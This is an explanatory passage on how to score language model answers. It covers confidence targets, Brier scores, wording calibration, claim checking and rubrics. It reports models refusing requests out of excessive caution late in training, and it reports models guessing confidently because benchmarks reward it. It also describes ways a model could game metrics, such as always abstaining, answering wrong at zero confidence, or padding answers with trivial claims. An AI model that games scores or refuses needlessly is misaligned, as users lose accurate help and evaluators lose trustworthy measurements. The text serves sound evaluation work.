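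- If quality falls, try applying only part of the correction. If half of it improves quality, the full version was too strong. If no fraction helps, the correction is probably removing useful information.

A good result applies only to the features the evaluator measured. Miao and colleagues (2025) tested a similar length penalty on three other language models. The answers still got worse late in training, this time because the models began refusing requests out of excessive caution. An evaluator who tracked only length, confidence and sycophancy could have missed this change.

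## What to score instead

The right measure depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A count is enough for some purposes, but others require a known correct answer, many answers to average over, or someone who understands the subject.

### When a surface check is enough

Measure a surface feature when the feature is itself a requirement. If a form accepts at most 100 words, a 130-word answer fails, however good it is. If another program will read the output as JSON, a standard data format, one missing bracket can make it useless, and a parser will always detect the error. A company that has banned the phrase "guaranteed returns" can search for it. These checks test the requirements directly, so the objections to word counts and hedge penalties as measures of quality don't apply.

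As with required disclaimers, the evaluator should report the results of format and length checks separately from quality. An empty JSON object is valid JSON, and 90 words of nonsense can meet a word limit, so passing these checks is not evidence that the answer is good.

### Making "I don't know" worth saying

Many benchmarks discourage models from admitting doubt, even without counting hedges. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" earns the same as a mistake. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that declining to answer is never the best choice under this rule.

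If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or no answer earns none, a model whose best answer has a probability p of being right averages p points by giving it and 0 by declining. Some answer always has a chance above zero, so guessing has the higher expected score, even when the model is picking a stranger's birthday from 365 days. If two models have the same knowledge, but one declines when uncertain and the other always guesses, the second will have the higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why confident falsehoods survive the training meant to remove them, since developers tune models to do well on such tests.

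"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model marks answers from 1 to 10, but an admission of ignorance may still score below a "fair" answer that contains made-up facts. The lack of credit matters less in IFEval, one of the nine, which uses programs to check whether a model followed instructions about matters such as format, because "I don't know" is rarely a sensible reply to those instructions. It is more serious in tests of knowledge and reasoning, which make up most of the list.

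Adding a separate test for false statements would not fix this, in their view, because a model that did well on it would still lose on the others. They propose changing the established benchmarks by adding a *confidence target*. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses

penalty = t / (1 − t)

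A model with a probability p of being right then expects p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is above t. Here is what happens to a model that is 60% sure:

| Target (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | 0.6 | answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | "I don't know" |
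| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.0 | "I don't know" |

The September 2025 text prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3. Copying the printed value sets the wrong target, because a penalty of 2 makes answering worthwhile above 67% confidence instead of 75%. At 70% confidence, answering would then have an expected score of 0.1, although the instructions are to abstain below 75%.

Kalai and colleagues point out that the American SAT once penalized wrong answers and that some Indian entrance exams have done so too. They propose also stating the target in every prompt. If the penalty is secret, a cautious model scores better when it is harsh and a bold model scores better when it is mild, so no model is best in general unless it is always right. If the target is explicit, one model can in principle do best at every setting.

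### Who uses confidence targets

Several newer benchmarks score abstention this way. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual recall, penalises wrong answers but not refusals. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, the current version's scores range from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones, which corresponds to a target of 50%. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that answer questions from a collection of documents, with a penalty of 4 and therefore a target of 80%. It doesn't tell the products the rule, because it aims to measure how cautious they are as sold.

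These are new tests, whereas Kalai and colleagues wanted changes to the established ones. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) finds that MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K still give no points for declining to answer. A blind guess on MMLU's four-option questions earns 0.25 points on average. All four benchmarks date from 2021 or earlier, so they are weaker evidence about the tests that developers compete on today.

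A program can exploit the rule by answering "I don't know" to every question, which earns a score of 0. When AA-Omniscience appeared, only three of 36 models scored above 0, as Ravikumar notes, so this program would have matched or beaten the other 33. Evaluators should therefore publish each model's score alongside the share of questions it answered.

High targets also magnify the effect of mistakes in the answer key. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of MMLU questions. If each of those errors caused a right answer to count as wrong, a model that knew everything would get 0.94 points per question under right-or-wrong grading, but only 0.35 at t = 0.9. At t = 0.95, it would score below a program that refuses to answer. A target of 90% or more therefore needs a much cleaner answer key than ordinary grading does.

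### Do models follow the target?

A model scores better under a fair rule if it abstains at the right time, but as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, the rule doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. A simpler problem is that the model may ignore the number in the prompt.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this on 12 versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts stated the rule in an equivalent form, in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t. At a target of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, so the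 models were responding to the offered phrase and hardly at all to the target.

Without the extra line, a higher target even made them abstain slightly less. Some decisions were inconsistent in a way no estimate of confidence could explain, such as declining a question at a target of 50% but answering it at 90%. Such inconsistencies affected up to 40% of the questions in one model version. Moon also told the models the probability that a given answer was right, so they only had to compare two numbers. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the rule and 1 means following it exactly.

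Larger models seem to do better, but not well. Moon describes a 2026 case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models abstained more as the target rose. At targets of 75% and 90%, all four still scored below a program that always abstains. Stating the payoffs in the prompt has had limited effect too. *I-CALM* (2026) offers 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 70%. By Moon's account, models in that study reacted much more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), the abstention rate hardly changed as the stated penalty grew. Training is not an easy remedy either. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) cites an earlier attempt to train a model on varying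 targets, in which the trained model gave false answers at much the same rate at every target.

This criticism applies more to how people read the results than to the rule itself. A high abstention rate may reflect only the wording of the prompt. To find out whether a model understands the target, an evaluator has to run the same questions at several targets and check that the model answers fewer as the target rises.

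The alternative is to apply the target outside the model. The evaluator collects an answer, estimates how likely it is to be right, and discards it if the estimate is too low, so a higher target can't lead to more answers. Moon got the estimate by asking the model in a new conversation whether its answer was correct, then adjusting the result using questions with known answers. This method beat the "I abstain" prompt at a target of 50% when the adjustment came from the test questions themselves. When Moon took the adjustment from one trivia set and applied it to another, the method did worse than the prompt at 75%. The evaluator therefore needs marked answers to questions much like the real ones.

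### Scoring a stated probability

A confidence target reveals only whether a model's confidence is above or below one threshold. If the model states a probability, the *Brier score* uses its exact value. The evaluator takes the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then averages over many answers, so lower scores are better.

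Take the model that is 60% sure again. If it claims certainty, it pays 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, which averages 0.40. If it says 60%, it pays 0.16 when right and 0.36 when wrong:

0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24

No other claim does better. For a true probability p, the average cost is

(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is zero when c equals p, and the second depends only on how much the model knows. A score like this, under which honesty is the best strategy, is called a *proper scoring rule*.

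The constructed scorer from the Chaucer example would deduct 2 points for "probably" whether or not the doubt was justified, but the Brier score penalises only unjustified doubt. If a model is 99% sure and says 60%, its average penalty rises from about 0.01 to 0.16. So the Brier score also penalises the needless caveat about the number of days in a leap year, without discouraging one about Chaucer's birthplace.

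The confidence-target rule and the Brier score are closely related. Multiplying the rule's points by 1 − t makes a right answer earn 1 − t and a wrong one lose t. Suppose a model answers whenever its stated probability exceeds the target. Its average score over every target from 0 to 1 is then half a point for a right answer or zero for a wrong one, minus half the Brier score. An evaluator who knows how serious mistakes are in a particular product can choose one target, and otherwise can use the Brier score to cover them all.

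Small changes to such a formula can ruin it. In *VB* (2026), a test of whether models can tell what is visible in an image, a right answer earns the model's stated confidence, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns 0.25. The designers wanted to keep wrong answers with low confidence from scoring well. But since a wrong answer earns 0 at any confidence, a model should always claim 100%. And where one of two labels is correct, picking the likelier one at 100% confidence earns at least 0.5 on average, so a model should never abstain for 0.25.

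A model could also get a perfect Brier score by deliberately answering every question wrong and assigning each answer 0% confidence, so the evaluator has to report accuracy as well. A perfect calibration error is even easier to get. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and assigns 60% confidence to every answer has zero calibration error, but a user can't tell which answers to trust. Another model assigns 90% confidence to 60 answers and gets 54 right, and assigns 15% to the other 40 and gets 6 right. It also has zero calibration error, but its Brier score is better (0.105 instead of 0.24) because its confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

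### Scoring the wording

Most answers express uncertainty with words such as "probably" rather than percentages. To score them, an evaluator first has to find out what probability each phrase conveys to readers, and then compare that probability with how often answers using the phrase are right.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, carried out the first step in seven languages. For each language, ten people read 80 answers that expressed different degrees of confidence and gave the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to attach to each one. A reader's range was about 23 percentage points wide on average in English and 29 in Hindi. Readers also disagreed a good deal with one another, so the researchers fitted a curve to each phrase's ranges instead of assigning it a single number. A program can then estimate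 the value of a new phrase from similar ones, with an average error of about 7.5 points.

A table of English phrases will not work in translation. Italian and Hindi readers gave the least confident phrases higher probabilities than readers of most other languages did, and Japanese readers gave the most confident phrases lower ones. Some of these differences may come from the phrases themselves, since GPT-5 mini wrote them and native speakers did not check all of them before the study.

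For the second step, Terranova and colleagues gave 23 open models 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each language and tested how well four signs of confidence matched accuracy. The probability that a model assigned to its chosen option was the best guide, followed by how often it picked the same option in ten attempts. Hedges came third, and percentages that the model wrote out, which tended to be multiples of five, came last. When a smaller group of models answered without seeing any options, hedges did slightly better than the probabilities the models assigned to their words, but both were poor, with calibration errors of 0.49 for hedges and 0.54 for probabilities.

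An evaluator can also compare an answer's wording with the model's consistency over repeated attempts, as Liu and Cohan did. This requires no answer key and shows whether the wording matches the model's own state. But a model can repeat the same misconception in every attempt, so the evaluator still has to measure accuracy to judge whether a user should rely on the answer.

In May 2026, Yeh, Dong and colleagues, in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, went further and corrected the wording. Their method works as follows:

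1. The model answers a question 20 times, and another model groups the answers by meaning. The share in the largest group is one possible estimate of confidence.
2. A formula adjusts the estimate to match past accuracy.
3. A program looks up the five hedging phrases whose perceived confidence is closest to the adjusted estimate.
4. A language model rewrites the answer with the help of those phrases.

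Step 2 adjusts the estimate by converting it to log-odds, multiplying by one number, adding another, and converting the result back to a probability. The two numbers come from questions with known answers. For instance, a multiplier of 0.5 and an added term of −0.25 change an estimate of 90% to 70%, which would suit a model that is right only 70% of the time when it seems 90% sure.

Yeh and colleagues tried this on five models and three sets of questions. With the 20-answer estimate, calibration error in the wording fell by 45% to 59%. It fell by 30% to 62% when the adjustment came from a different set of questions. Asking a model to hedge when uncertain did worse, as did giving the rewriting model the adjusted estimate without a list of phrases.

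These gains were measured with language models standing in for human readers. The same three models assigned probabilities to the phrases and judged the rewritten answers, and all three were also among the five models tested. The researchers checked the panel of three against human ratings, but if the models misread a phrase in the same way, the method would look better than it is. Generating 20 answers to deliver one also takes a lot of computation.

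Both approaches have other weaknesses. As the earlier evidence on hedges showed, answers containing the same phrase may be more accurate on one set of questions than on another, so the evaluator has to repeat the comparison for each new subject. A long answer may also hedge one claim and assert five others, and a single probability for the whole text would not show the difference.

### Checking claims one at a time

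A natural way to score a long answer is to split it into separate claims and check each against a reliable source. Answer B contains three claims about Chaucer: that he was born in Canterbury, that he was born in 1400, and that he met the pilgrims there as a boy. A checker with any good biography would reject the first two and find no support for the third. The cheerful opening and the phrase "research shows" would earn no points, because they are not claims about Chaucer.

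How the evaluator combines the results matters, because a model can game each formula in a different way. If the score is the number of true claims, a model can raise it by listing trivial ones. Adding that Chaucer was a poet, that he wrote in English and that London is on the Thames would raise the score by three without helping the user. If the score is the percentage of claims that are true, the same padding hides mistakes. An answer with four true claims and one false one scores 80%. Adding 15 trivial truths raises the score to 95% without correcting the false claim. A very short answer can also score 100% by making one safe claim.

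A sounder approach is to decide beforehand which facts the answer needs, count how many of them it contains, and report the number of false claims separately. Repeated claims should count once. The checker has to keep hedges when it splits the text into claims, or "perhaps in London" becomes "in London" and the answer loses credit for its caution.

The main drawback of checking each claim is the number of steps. An answer with 20 claims takes one step to split into claims and 20 to check, so 1,000 such answers take 21,000 steps, many of which involve a search. Language models can do this work, but they can miss claims or accept a source that only seems relevant, so a person should check a sample.

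### Rubrics written for the question

True claims are not always useful ones. To measure usefulness, an evaluator can write a rubric for each question, a list of what a good answer must contain, before seeing any answers. One for the Chaucer question might be:

- 2 points for placing his birth in the early 1340s
- 1 point for naming London as the likely place
- 1 point for explaining that no record of the birth survives
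- minus 1 point for presenting the date or place as certain

Answer A gets 4 points. Answer C, which has the same facts without the hedges, gets 3, and Answer B gets −1. A careful reader would choose the same order, which is the reverse of the surface scorer's. The rubric doesn't penalize C's padding, so an evaluator who cares about brevity would also need to set a length limit.

Rubrics are hard to produce because someone who knows the subject has to write a separate list of items for every question. They also penalise good answers that the writer didn't foresee. A model that can guess the items can cover all the possibilities, for example by naming London, Canterbury and Kent as likely birthplaces, so an item should require the answer to commit to one position. An LLM judge applying the rubric may still be influenced by tone or length, though less so when the question is narrow, such as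 whether the answer mentions the missing record. Testing the judge on the pairs used to audit an ordinary judge will show whether the rubric helped.

General rubrics, which apply the same criteria to every question, take less work. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested how well nine of them predict which of two long answers people prefer. They assembled 1.3 million preferences on about 300,000 questions from Reddit, Stack Exchange, Chatbot Arena and an earlier study of long answers. Many of the preferences are indirect. On Reddit and Stack Exchange, a comment counts as preferred over another if it was posted later but got a higher score.

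The researchers scored a sample of about 5,000 pairs on all nine criteria and fitted a logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the scores. It picked the preferred answer 68.3% of the time, compared with 69.4% for GPT-4o and about 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Giving GPT-4o the definitions of the nine criteria raised its result only to 69.8%. None of the three is still a leading model, so a newer judge might do better, but disagreement among the voters limits how well any method can do.

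The advantage of the weighted sum is that anyone can see what it rewards:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 |
| Completeness | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | 0.17 |
| Use of examples | 0.12 |
| Fluency | 0.09 |
| Factuality | 0.05 |
| Specificity | 0.04 |
| Grammar | −0.04 |
| Relevance | −0.31 |

Factuality, which the researchers measured with a claim-checking tool called VeriScore, had almost no weight. The voters may not have noticed errors, the tool may have missed them, or the two answers may seldom have differed in accuracy. Whatever the reason, a scorer with these weights would be a poor choice for medical advice. The negative weight on relevance is also hard to defend as a standard of quality. It may be negative because relevance overlaps with completeness and coherence, which already have large weights.

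Jahan and colleagues say the simple model lacks the biases they found in LLM judges. When GPT-4o disagreed with people, for instance, it chose the longer answer in 248 of 419 cases. The simple model is a regression with no direct term for length, but language models supplied its scores for coherence, completeness and relevance, and a preference for long answers could enter through those scores. Getting them also costs money. The model's agreement with voters shows that it can predict their preferences, which may themselves depend on surface features.

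The table below matches each common question to a suitable measure. The last column gives a second measure to report, so that a model can't do well by exploiting the first.

| What the evaluator wants to know | Suitable measure | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer meet a fixed requirement? | Pass-or-fail check by a program | Correctness |
| Does the model know when not to answer? | Confidence-target score at several targets | Share of questions answered |
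| Are its stated probabilities honest? | Brier score | Accuracy |
| Does its wording convey the right confidence? | Readers' probabilities for each phrase, compared with accuracy | How well the wording separates right answers from wrong ones |
| Are its statements true? | Claim-by-claim check | Number of needed facts included |
| Does it cover what the user needs? | Rubric written for the question | Number of false claims |
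| Which answer do people prefer? | Human votes, or a judge tested against them | Accuracy and length |
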